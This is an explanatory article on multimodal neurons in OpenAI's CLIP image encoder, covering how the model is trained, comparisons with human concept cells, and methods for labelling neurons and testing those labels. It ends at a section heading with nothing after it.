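# Multimodal neurons in CLIP: how to test for neurons that respond to abstract concepts, and what they mean for interpretability and misuse

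## What CLIP is and what was found inside it

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that score how well an image and a piece of text match. OpenAI released the first models in January 2021. Two months later, OpenAI researchers reported that some units in the part of CLIP that processes images respond to one subject whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing, or its name written in the image. They called these units multimodal neurons, after cells in the brains of epilepsy patients that respond similarly. These units matter to people who examine such models because they are often easy to label and because writing in an image can change the model's answer through them.

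### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP has two encoders. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The text encoder is a transformer, the kind of network that also underlies chatbots. Neither encoder has access to the other's input. They meet only at the end, when the model compares the two vectors by their cosine similarity:

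cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator divides out their lengths, so the similarity depends only on their directions. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

OpenAI trained both encoders together on images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. Each training step takes a batch of N such pairs and computes all N × N similarities between its images and its captions. Only N of those combinations are true pairs. Write s(i, j) for the similarity of image i and caption j, and t for a scale factor that the model learns along the way. The penalty for image i is then

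−log [ exp(t · s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(t · s(i, j)) ]

which is small when the image is much closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch. A matching penalty runs the other way, from each caption to all the images, and training adjusts both encoders to lower the average of the two. The name "contrastive" comes from this use of the wrong captions as counterexamples. Nobody has to sort the images into categories beforehand.

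A network trained this way can classify pictures into categories chosen after training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each description into a vector. The model picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's vector. To get percentages, it multiplies the similarities by the scale factor, which is about 100 in the trained models, and applies the same exponential formula as in training.

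If an image has similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 to three descriptions, scaling by 100 turns them into 30, 25 and 20. The first description outweighs the second by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and the third by e¹⁰, about 22,000. The first description's share is therefore 1 / (1 + 1/148 + 1/22,000), or about 99.3%. The second gets about 0.7% and the third almost nothing. Without the scaling, the shares would be 35%, 33% and 32%.

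These percentages only compare the listed descriptions with one another, so the model gives a confident-looking answer even if none of the descriptions fits. A small change in the image's vector can also change the percentages a lot. In this example, a shift of 0.05 in one similarity is enough to turn near-certainty into a tie.

### The parts of the image encoder

OpenAI built two kinds of image encoder. The older design is a convolutional network, which passes small filters over the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Later layers apply further filters to those records, which lets them detect larger and more complicated patterns than the edges and textures detected by earlier layers. The 2021 work centres on RN50-x4, which OpenAI describes as a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scaled up fourfold. A neuron here is one unit of a layer, and its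 activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A convolutional neuron has one activation at each image position, and researchers usually reduce these to one number per image by taking the average or the maximum.

The other design is the vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and gives each patch its own vector. *Can neurons speak?* (Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) uses ViT-L/14, a common version in which the patches form a 24 by 24 grid and each of the 576 positions holds 1,024 numbers. In every layer, attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give every other position and brings in a weighted mixture of what they hold. Neurons then process each position separately. One extra position, the class token, corresponds to no patch. It collects information from the others layer by layer, and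 its final state becomes the image's vector. LLaVA-1.5, a language model that accepts pictures, uses the same ViT-L/14 to process them, so what happens inside CLIP's image encoder can affect other models too.

A neuron in either design may not represent anything a person would recognise. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as bridges and dental X-rays. A multimodal neuron also responds to inputs that look nothing alike, but those inputs share a subject. Telling the two apart requires judging which things belong together, and people can disagree about that.

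### Cells that respond to people in the human brain

The comparison with the brain goes back to an experiment that Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) reported in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. Their subjects were eight patients whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. To find where the seizures began, surgeons had implanted fine electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, choosing the locations only on medical grounds. This region deep in the brain includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

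In a first session, usually in the morning, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made any cell fire. Later the same day, they showed the patient three to eight different views of each of those subjects, presenting each view six times for one second. Over 21 sessions they recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single cells and 650 were small groups of neighbouring cells whose signals the researchers could not separate.

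Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, where a response meant firing at least five standard deviations above the resting level. On average, these units responded to under 3% of the pictures. To test whether a unit responded to a subject rather than to a particular photograph, the researchers scored how well its firing distinguished pictures of that subject from all the others, then repeated the calculation for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. For 51 units, the real subject's score was higher than that of every random group.

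The most famous of these cells, in the right hippocampus of one patient, responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including ones of her dressed as Catwoman, to a drawing of her, and to the written name "Halle Berry". It did not respond to other pictures of Catwoman. Another unit fired for the Sydney Opera House, for the words "Sydney Opera", and for the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house.

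The Halle Berry cell was unusual in responding to a written name. The team showed names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and only eight of the 132 responsive units fired selectively for both a subject and its name. Pictures and written names are both visual, but in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues also had patients listen to spoken names. Some cells responded to the same person across pictures, writing and sound. One of them, in the left hippocampus, fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name. It also fired for the actress Whoopi Goldberg, but less.

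Cells like these are similar to ones proposed in the 1960s. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that the neuroscientist Lettvin proposed cells that respond to one familiar person, such as one's grandmother, and that Konorski proposed similar "gnostic" cells at about the same time. In the strict form of the idea, one cell stands for one person and nothing else. Quian Quiroga and his co-authors rejected that reading of their own results because some of their units responded to more than one person or object, and because half an hour of testing covers only a tiny part of what a patient might recognise.

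Their remaining argument is statistical. If a patient knew 10,000 people, places and things, and each cell responded to exactly one of them, a session with 94 pictures would include a given cell's subject less than one time in a hundred. The researchers found effective pictures so readily that each cell probably responds to more subjects than the few they tried. However, *An extension of the localist representation theory*, a 2013 article, uses the Oprah Winfrey cell and a similar one for Saddam Hussein as evidence for grandmother cells. Much depends on whether a grandmother cell must respond to only one subject, and the weaker response to Whoopi Goldberg is evidence against that strict version. The term now in common use, "concept cell", does not require exclusivity.

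Recent recordings have reopened the more basic question of whether these cells respond to meaning at all or only to appearance. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus*, recorded 3,581 neurons in 19 patients over four experiments. In the main one, patients looked at 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each. The researchers fed the same photographs to a face-recognition network and used its activations to make a map on which similar faces lie close together. Of the 102 neurons that responded to more than one celebrity, 42 had preferred celebrities who all fell within one region of the map.

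To separate visual likeness from association, Cao and colleagues then asked patients how strongly they associated the celebrities with one another. Of the 62 neurons in this comparison, 16 followed visual likeness alone, 6 followed association alone, 21 followed both and 19 followed neither. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala and hippocampus* describes a similar code for everyday objects, based on 3,173 neurons.

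Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, dispute this interpretation. They object that Cao's team showed each photograph only once and used a weak threshold of two standard deviations to count responses, so many could be false positives. They also consider the shapes of the regions on the map arbitrary, and argue that the cells fire too late for visual perception. The objection to the threshold has some force, because the 2005 study required five standard deviations. The timing objection is weaker, because the 438 milliseconds they cite is for neurons that responded to a single person, whereas the neurons that followed appearance fired at about 264 milliseconds. Cao's team also used ten photographs of each celebrity, which provides some of the repetition lost by showing each photograph only once.

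Neither side can settle the matter with faces alone, because people who are associated with each other often look alike too. In Cao's data, patients' ratings of likeness and association were positively correlated (0.40). Written names help separate the two, since the letters of "Halle Berry" don't look like her face. Arruda and Quian Quiroga show a cell that fired for photographs of the actor Mr. T and for his written name. It also fired for Dolph Lundgren, who appeared in the same series of films, but not for Sylvester Stallone, the star of that series. This is only one cell, but visual likeness is a poor explanation for its response to the name.

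Researchers also disagree about whether a cell represents a person in general or a person within one remembered event. Some recent studies report cells tied to particular episodes. However, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) found in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe* that context had little effect on the responses. Drawing on this result, Arruda and Quian Quiroga argue that the cells represent people and things, and that memories of events arise when several such cells fire together.

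### The Spider-Man neuron

In March 2021 Goh, Olah and colleagues published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which claimed that CLIP's image encoder contains neurons that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and images of its name. Their leading example was neuron 244 in the penultimate layer of RN50-x4. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh came across it while looking through the images that most activated each neuron. The article compared it with the Halle Berry cell and with a face detector from Inception v1, an earlier network trained to name the objects in photographs.

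| What the image contains | Halle Berry cell (human hippocampus) | Neuron 244 (CLIP) | Neuron 483 (Inception v1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Halle Berry, including in costume | Spider-Man in costume; spiders | Human faces |
| Drawings | A sketch of her | Comics and drawings of Spider-Man; spider icons | No significant response |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and some others | No significant response |

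Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, all of which had convolutional image encoders. The neurons responded to many subjects besides people and fictional heroes. Like the human cells, they were not limited to one subject each. A neuron for Barack Obama, for example, also responded more weakly to Michelle Obama. CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it can recognise and represents them with combinations of neurons.

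In these claims, "text" means rendered text, words that appear inside a picture and reach the model as pixels through the image encoder. Captions go into the text encoder instead. Neuron 244 is in the image encoder and has no access to captions when the model runs, so its response to the word "spider" means the image encoder has learned to connect the shapes of those letters with pictures of spiders. Goh and colleagues found this more interesting than the agreement between CLIP's two encoders, which training directly rewards. They suggested that the agreement might be likened to a human cell's response to a spoken name.

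An image encoder can learn this from captions. A photograph of a man in a superhero costume, a comic-book cover and a poster with the hero's name on it have few pixels in common, but people write similar captions for all three. Training moves each image's vector towards its caption's vector, which also brings the three image vectors closer together. Captions also require cultural knowledge, since a good caption for a picture of a politician or a football match often depends on knowing who is in it.

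The article's explanation is that networks trained on language tend to develop topic features, which are directions in their vectors that stand for a subject such as sport or religion. For CLIP's two encoders to agree, either the text encoder has to give up these features or the image encoder has to build visual counterparts. The neurons are evidence that the image encoder built them.

This is a plausible account, though Goh and colleagues arrived at it after the discovery and did not test it by training a matched network without captions. The contrast with Inception v1 is limited evidence, because that network differs from CLIP in its design and training images as well as its task. They also examined an experimental version of CLIP that had learned to predict captions word by word, with no contrastive penalty, and its features seemed much the same. This suggests that the cause is the captions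 more than the particular way CLIP matches them to images. Goh and colleagues also left open the possibility that earlier models contain similar neurons that nobody has noticed.

OpenAI's announcement went further than the article and presented the neurons as a clue to a mechanism that artificial and natural vision may share. The evidence is that CLIP's neurons and the human cells respond in similar ways, but there is at least one large difference in where they sit. Quian Quiroga's team noted that patients who lose parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally, which suggests that the human cells there serve memory more than sight. Neuron 244, by contrast, lies on the path from the pixels to the vector that CLIP uses for its answer.

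Goh and colleagues also warned that "concept neurons", a term from neuroscience, might lead people to read too much into artificial neurons. They preferred to think of the neurons they found in CLIP as the visual version of a topic feature, a unit that becomes active for whatever tends to appear with a subject. Spiders, a masked hero and the printed word "spider" all belong to one such topic, and a neuron can respond to all of them even if CLIP has nothing like a person's understanding that the hero is a man and the spider an animal.

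## Finding out what a neuron responds to

An activation is only a number, so researchers have to work out what a CLIP neuron responds to by changing the input and watching how the activation changes. Goh and colleagues tested neurons with photographs, images of words, computer-generated images and captions. A search using one type of input can miss a subject that another finds.

### Ranking photographs and words

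The simplest search runs a large collection of images through the image encoder and sorts them by one neuron's activation. The top images are called the neuron's dataset examples. They often include things nobody would have thought to test, which is how the Spider-Man neuron was found. However, they don't show which part of a picture matters. If every top image shows a spider on a web, the neuron might respond to the spider, to the web, or to thin lines that meet at a point. The search also can't reveal a neuron's response to a subject missing from the collection.

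The top images are also unusual cases. Goh and colleagues note that activations tend to become exponentially rarer as they get stronger, so most of a neuron's responses are much weaker than its responses to its top images.

For a second ranking, team member Chelsea Voss measured how neurons respond to dictionary words drawn as images. These images contain only letters, so a strong response must come from the writing. To roughly count geographic neurons, the team compared the five words that activated each neuron most with a list of place names, related adjectives and currencies. In RN50-x4, all five words were geographic for 64 neurons, or 2.5% of the layer.

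That count is too low, because a neuron for Canada may respond strongly to "hockey" and one for Germany to "volkswagen". The researchers grouped the neurons by how many of their top five words were geographic, then estimated how many in each group were regional. Their total estimate was about 4%, or as much as 8% under a looser definition. Word rankings also work poorly for subjects that are hard to name in one word, such as a style of drawing, and they can't show whether the neuron responds to pictures.

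### Computing an image for one neuron

Feature visualization creates a new image instead of searching through existing ones. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats this many times. The resulting image contains whatever raises the activation most, with less incidental background than a photograph.

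Visualizations can help show whether a neuron has one subject or several. One neuron in the older network Inception v1 responded to both cars and cat heads. Its visualizations showed a complete cat head with whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. Goh and colleagues concluded that the neuron responded to two unrelated things, not to a shared feature such as headlights that look like cats' eyes. Visualizations can also show details that researchers don't recognize. One for a South African region neuron in CLIP included the letters "Imbewu", which the researchers then learned was the name of a South African television drama.

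The method works less well for neurons that respond to many kinds of image, as multimodal neurons do. The program may blend the kinds into nonsense or show only one. The team also had trouble getting the method to work on the largest CLIP models and couldn't identify why.

For neurons with several facets, Goh developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the image towards a chosen theme such as faces, text or buildings. The researchers first collect images of the theme and train a linear probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell them from ordinary images using the activations in CLIP's lower layers. The program then looks for an image x that maximizes

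f(g(x)) + wᵀ ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) )

Here g(x) is the list of lower-layer activations for the image, and f turns that list into the activation of the neuron under study. The first term is therefore ordinary feature visualization. In the second term, w is the list of the probe's weights, which are positive for lower-layer units that are evidence for the theme and negative for those that are evidence against it. The gradient ∇f(g(x)) shows how a small increase in each unit would affect the neuron. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and multiplying by wᵀ gives the weighted sum of the results.

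Suppose the theme is faces and three lower-layer units respond to eyes, skin and the strokes of letters. Their activations are 2, 2 and 3, their probe weights are +1, +1 and −1, and their gradients are 0.5, 0 and 0.4. The second term is then (2 × 0.5) + (2 × 0) − (3 × 0.4) = −0.2. The program can improve this score by adding eyes or removing letters. Adding skin does not help, because the skin unit has no effect on the neuron.

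A simpler bonus, wᵀg(x), would reward skin anyway. Goh and colleagues found that it produced much worse pictures, and they think the gradient helps by filtering out units irrelevant to the neuron. The method still depends on someone choosing the right themes. The objective also pushes the image towards a face, so a clear face in the result doesn't show how strongly the neuron responds to real faces. Photographs are needed to check that.

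### Searching for a matching caption

The last search uses the text encoder. CLIP's score for an image and a caption depends almost linearly on the neurons in the image encoder's last layer, if we simplify how the model combines image positions. Each caption therefore gives each neuron a weight, which measures how much that neuron's activation raises or lowers the score. A hill-climbing program edits a caption step by step to increase the weight it gives one neuron.

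For a neuron that responds to shocked faces, the search produced text beginning "omg!". For a neuron that responds mainly to jails, it produced "mason correctional corrections". Much of the text is garbled, and the researchers picked the published examples by hand from a set of 28. Unlike the other methods, the search finds captions that the neuron supports rather than images that activate it. The captions and images usually agree, but the captions can reveal a secondary use. The jail neuron, for instance, also helps CLIP represent emotions such as feeling persecuted.

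### Families of neurons

OpenAI published an online catalogue called Microscope, which contains feature visualizations, dataset examples and matching texts for every neuron in RN50-x4. Goh and colleagues selected neurons from four CLIP models, including RN50-x4, and sorted them into families by hand. They looked at hundreds of inputs for each neuron before choosing its label.

Some neurons respond to a particular person. One for Jesus Christ responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him and his written name, and another responds to Lady Gaga. Donald Trump was the only person with a neuron in every CLIP model the team examined. The other people with neurons vary from model to model, but whether someone has one seems to depend on how often they appear in the training data and how strongly people react to them.

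Region neurons respond to place names, buildings, clothing, wildlife and well-known people from an area. Many also respond to the right part of a world map, even one without labels. A Northern Hemisphere neuron responds to moose, coniferous forests and the top third of the map. Another neuron responds only to the west coast of the United States. RN50-x4 has three neurons for parts of Africa. Other neurons respond to a region only secondarily, such as an entrepreneurship neuron that responds weakly to California. For these, the researchers recommend testing several maps and the names of countries or cities, since a weak response to part of one map may be a coincidence.

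The team found dozens of emotion neurons. The one for happiness responds to smiles and to the word "joy". The one for surprise responds to "OMG!" and to surprised faces, even when most of the face is hidden. These neurons detect signs of an emotion, which may not match how the person in the picture feels.

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional universes | Characters and ideas from one invented world | Spider-Man (neuron 244), including the name Peter Parker; Star Wars |
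| Brands | The identity of a brand | Similar to person neurons, but for brands |
| Time | Signs of a time of day, season, year or era | A morning neuron that also responds to breakfast; one for the years 2000–2012 |
| Counting | Repeated copies of the same person or thing | Neurons 17, 202 and 310 |
| Art styles | How someone drew, rendered or photographed the image | Neurons 75, 122 and 587 |
| Image features | Objects or other properties of the image | Watermarks; signs of digital alteration (neuron 1640) |
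| Colours | Objects of one colour and words linked to it | A yellow neuron that responds to "banana" and "lemon" |

Typographic neurons respond to spelling more than meaning. One detects the ending "-ing" in different font sizes and in rotated text. Its activation depends roughly on how many letters one would have to add, remove or replace to turn the text into the target string. Goh and colleagues suspect that such neurons help CLIP represent words it can't fully read.

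These families don't cover everything CLIP can recognise. OpenAI's researchers noticed that it could often identify their own photographs as San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but they couldn't find a San Francisco neuron. They think the information is spread over many neurons.

### How many neurons have a clear subject

To estimate how common such neurons are, the researchers examined 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic but had facets that made sense, such as a neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The researchers could not identify a subject for the remaining 6%.

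In a sample of 50, these percentages correspond to 38, 9 and 3 neurons. The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that the judges were too generous. The judges were the same researchers who had developed the search tools and were looking for meaningful neurons. Three neurons are also too few to estimate the uninterpretable share well, since a standard exact interval runs from about 1% to 17%. The result doesn't cover earlier layers. It also doesn't show how many of the 38 were multimodal, because a neuron can be interpretable without responding to words.

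### Comparing words as pictures

Images of words can also show how whole groups of neurons respond. Goh and colleagues made a vector for each word by drawing it as an image, recording the activations of the image encoder's neurons, and subtracting the average activations for 10,000 English words. Without the subtraction, almost any two words have similar vectors, because both images show black letters on a white background. One pair had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 before subtraction.

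In CLIP, the nearest neighbours of "France", meaning the words with the most similar vectors, included "French", "Paris" and "Notre", which are related in meaning, but also "Francis" and "Pairs", which only look similar. The nearest neighbours in vectors that an earlier language model learned from text were Austria, Belgium and Germany. CLIP's vectors therefore mix topics with spelling. Arithmetic such as "King" − "Man" + "Woman" sometimes gives "Queen", but only after removing the neurons that respond to spelling.

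CLIP can also read some words in other languages, even though OpenAI filtered the training data to be in English. A "positivity" neuron responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and to the Indonesian "Selamat". The researchers found no examples of words in non-Latin scripts activating neurons for their meanings. Arabic, Chinese or Japanese writing did activate the matching region neurons, apparently because CLIP recognised the script. If a neuron doesn't respond to a Chinese word for "spider", this may only mean that CLIP can't read the word.

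### Automatic labels

A layer can contain thousands of neurons, so several groups have built systems that label them automatically. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced one called MILAN, which writes a short description of each neuron. It starts with the 15 images that activate the neuron most and marks the regions where the activation is strong. To teach it how people describe such images, the researchers collected 60,000 descriptions of about 20,000 neurons from seven other networks. MILAN looks for the description d that maximizes

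log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where p(d | E) is the probability that a person would use the description for the image set E, and p(d) is the probability that they would use it for any neuron. The second term penalizes descriptions that fit almost everything.

Suppose people would describe a set of images as "an animal" with probability 0.2, and would describe a random neuron that way with probability 0.1. For "a dog's nose", the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.001. If λ is 1, "a dog's nose" scores higher, because 0.05/0.001 is 50 while 0.2/0.1 is only 2. But a large λ also discourages ordinary words like "the" and makes the text less fluent, so MILAN sets λ to 0.2, and "an animal" then scores higher.

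MILAN's descriptions were closer to human ones than those of older methods that chose descriptions from fixed lists. MILAN still made mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes. *CoSy* (2024), which presents a benchmark for neuron labels, notes that MILAN's reliance on one set of human descriptions limits its use on other kinds of images.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons without human descriptions. It takes a network, a set of unlabelled images and a list of possible labels, usually 20,000 common English words. It first uses CLIP to score how well each word matches each image. It then runs the same images through the network under study and records one neuron's average activation for each image. The neuron's label is the word whose scores best match its activations across the images.

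The results depend heavily on the measure used for that comparison. Oikarinen and Weng compared measures on the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one of 1,000 named classes. Cosine similarity found the right name for only 15.9% of the neurons. A measure that uses the neuron's 100 strongest images and penalizes words that fit many neurons reached 95%. This test is easy because the correct name is always among the candidates. On 500 randomly chosen neurons, the labels were a good match for 65.5% on average.

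CLIP-Dissect labels five layers of a standard network in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN. But it does not use the location of the activation within an image, and one word may not be enough to describe a complicated neuron. When it is used on CLIP itself, the CLIP model that supplies the labels may match an image containing the word "pizza" to pizza because of the writing. CLIP-Dissect could then give the same label to a neuron that responds to pictures of pizza and to one that responds only to the written word.

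*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that tests its guesses about a neuron before choosing a label. MAIA uses OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-4V to write short programs that run experiments. It usually starts with the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly, then generates or edits pictures to test possible explanations. For example, it can compare a bow tie on a pet with one on a child. To reduce the influence of the first guess, a fresh copy of GPT-4V with no access to earlier results can describe the images.

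The researchers tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three networks, including a CLIP model. Its labels predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three networks and were often about as good as those of human experts. MAIA could favour evidence for its first idea or draw conclusions from too few images, and its image tools sometimes failed to follow instructions. Its ready-made tools did not include a function for rendering a chosen word in plain type, which is the most direct way to test whether a neuron responds to written words.

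Later systems changed parts of this process. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) extends MAIA's tools to find which visual attributes a model relies on. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses an open version of MAIA and instructs the agent not to base a label on the worked examples in its prompt. The agent must give a final answer after 25 rounds of experiments. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether contrastive examples improve labels, including labels for directions extracted from CLIP's activations rather than for single neurons.

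*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) replaces the agent with a simpler loop. A small language model proposes a subject, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the system measures the neuron's average activation on them. The language model uses these scores to propose another subject. After ten rounds, it also tries a broader label based on the three best subjects. In one case, the labels went from "pool table" to "weightlifting" and then to "physical exercise".

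### Scoring the labels

Most neurons have no known correct label, so researchers have to score labels indirectly. The MAIA paper used another language model to write prompts for images that should or should not activate a neuron according to its label, then measured the activations. It also introduced 85 artificial neurons with known subjects. For these neurons, human judges preferred MAIA's labels to MILAN's 73% of the time and to human experts' labels 53% of the time.

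The CoSy benchmark also generates images from a neuron's label and compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on a control set. One of its scores, the AUC, is the probability that a random generated image activates the neuron more than a random control image, so 0.5 is chance. LINE scored 0.97 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.87 on a ResNet-50 classifier, although the models in this comparison did not include CLIP. LINE has an advantage because it chooses labels by how strongly images generated from them activate the neuron, which is close to what the benchmark measures.

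*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to models that predict how neurons in monkeys' visual cortex respond. For 96.1% of the neurons in one visual area, images generated from the labels produced responses above the 95th percentile of that neuron's responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random images.

It takes less work to check whether a label sorts real examples correctly. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) writes a label from up to five top examples and tests it on other activating examples and on random ones. It reports an F1 score, which is high only if the label fits most of the activating examples and few of the others. Random examples are often easy to rule out, so a label that is too broad can still score well. For a neuron that responds to dogs, the label "animals" would fit the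 dog pictures but not most pictures of buildings.

Asking people whether a label fits a neuron's top images is even more lenient. The label "animals" would pass for a neuron that responds only to dogs, because it fits every picture of a dog. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled subject across all images. Having three people check every image would cost about $600 per label, so they chose the most informative images for people to check and corrected for this selection. They also corrected for mistakes by the raters, who were wrong about 13% of the time in a test. These steps cut the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720.

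The two kinds of score can give very different impressions of how well a label fits. LINE's comparison also included a correlation test that used a model instead of human raters. Every method's average correlation was below 0.1 on every network, even where the AUC was 0.97. This may be partly because the model judged the images imperfectly, but a label can also fit a neuron's strongest responses and describe the rest poorly. In their own study of two vision models, Oikarinen and colleagues got the best results from labels that combine several subjects with different weights, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". These did better than descriptions from recent systems based on language models.

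## Testing whether the label fits the neuron

The images that activate a neuron most are a biased sample of what it responds to. If a neuron responds strongly to one subject and weakly to another, the top-ranked images may all show the first, even though the weaker responses can still affect the model's answer. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), a study of neurons in Inception v1 that respond to curved lines, raised this problem and recommended looking at a neuron's responses across the whole dataset.

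### Conditional probability plots

Goh and colleagues applied a method from the curve study to CLIP. It produces a conditional probability plot, which shows how the mix of subjects changes as a neuron's activation rises. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a large set of images from the same source as the training data through the model, and divide the range between the neuron's lowest and highest activations into bins of equal width.
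2. Take the same number of images from each bin. Extreme activations are so rare that filling the outermost bins means checking millions of images.
3. Give the images to a person without revealing the activations. This labeller looks through them and chooses a set of categories, guided by what the neuron is thought to respond to.
4. Have the labeller assign each image to a category, still without access to the activations, and calculate each category's share of every bin.

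Hiding the activations from labellers matters most for unclear images. A labeller who knew that a blurred face came from the top bin of a Donald Trump neuron would be more likely to see Trump in it.

The plots show activations in standard deviations from zero, because the raw scale is arbitrary. Very strong activations are much more common than they would be under a bell curve, so values above 30 standard deviations occur. The plots also include negative values, because the activations are recorded just before a step called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Negative values show what pushes a neuron down, but the rest of the network receives the same zero whether the value was −1 or −6.

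### The Donald Trump neuron

Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images for three neurons, including about 650 for the neuron that responds to Donald Trump. Of the images that activated this neuron above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Trump. The neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and also to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. It responds more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

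To compare people, the researchers searched the web for pictures of eleven public figures "giving a speech at a microphone". The shared setting made it less likely that a podium or a crowd explained the differences. They removed pictures without a clear view of the person's face and took the median activation for each person. The results roughly matched the researchers' own sense of how closely each person was associated with Trump, though they didn't measure that association separately.

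The strongest negative values came from pictures of musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, civil rights activists such as Martin Luther King Jr., and rainbow flags. The images about black and gay rights surprised the researchers, but the labelled set contained only four of them. The researchers then searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each phrase without first checking the activations. Values for these images were roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. Rainbow flags and photographs of King were consistently at −4 or below, while a picture of several black teenagers with raised fists was at only −2.5.

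The follow-up is stronger evidence than the original four images because the researchers chose the new images by subject, not by how strongly they activated the neuron. "Donald Trump" is a good label for this neuron's strongest responses, but its weaker responses fit a broader label, such as "Trump and the people and politics around him."

### Labels that change with the strength of the response

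The neuron that Goh and colleagues called "mental illness" also needs a broader label at low to medium activations, where it represents common unhappy feelings such as sadness. It responds to words for distress such as "depression" and "lonely", to words for treatment such as "therapy", and to insults such as "psycho". Drugs and sad or stressed faces activate it less. In the blind labelling, all the strongest activations belonged to categories for negative mental states, while many negative activations came from pets, travel photographs and sporting events. A user who treated every positive activation as a sign of mental illness would misread many ordinary pictures of sad people.

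A neuron for part of Africa showed a sharper change. Cammarata labelled more than 400 images for it. The strongest activations came mainly from clear national associations, such as flags, country names, maps, website domains, television networks and mobile phone companies. Medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture. The researchers' explanation is that every picture of a person contains some evidence about ethnicity, which is only weak evidence of a region, while flags are rarer but much stronger evidence.

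Someone who saw only the top images would probably label this neuron with the name of a region and miss that it usually responds to what people look like, which matters when checking a model for harmful associations. It would be just as hard to guess which images produce negative activations. These included images of the British flag, the Tesla logo and people of non-African descent, and many of the strongest negative activations came from military vehicles and handguns. Goh and colleagues speculated that this was because the neuron responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", and Ghana is more peaceful than most African countries, but they did not test this idea.

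The article's label for the neuron, "East Africa", also looks wrong, because Ghana is in West Africa. The researchers acknowledged that they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate the differences between CLIP's three Africa neurons. Blind labelling can't correct for that, because labellers can only use categories they recognise.

### What the plots leave out

A conditional probability plot measures precision, the share of images at a given activation that show the labelled subject, but not recall, the share of all images of the subject that activate the neuron. Suppose 100 images in a collection activate a neuron strongly and 90 of them show a certain person. The precision is 90%. If the collection contains 1,000 images of that person, the recall is only 9%.

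The plot would probably not reveal the other 910 images. If they all fell in a bin of 500,000 images near zero, they would make up less than 0.2% of it, and a random sample of 100 images from that bin would have about an 83% chance of including none of them.

The two measures are related by Bayes' rule:

P(subject | activation) = P(activation | subject) × P(subject) / P(activation)

The plot estimates the left side. Researchers can estimate the first term on the right by collecting pictures of a subject and recording the neuron's activation on each, as Goh and colleagues did with the speech photographs. This can reveal pictures of the subject that don't activate the neuron, but the result depends on how the researchers find the pictures. A search engine favours popular, clear photographs, which may activate the neuron more strongly than typical ones.

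Equal sampling from each bin can also make a label look more precise than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten images activate a neuron very strongly and all of them show the subject, while 10,000 activate it weakly and 5% of them show the subject. The average of the two bins is 52.5%, but only 510 of the 10,010 images show the subject, so the true precision over the whole range is about 5%. Calculating the true precision requires weighting each bin by the number of images it contains.

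### Can people predict the response?

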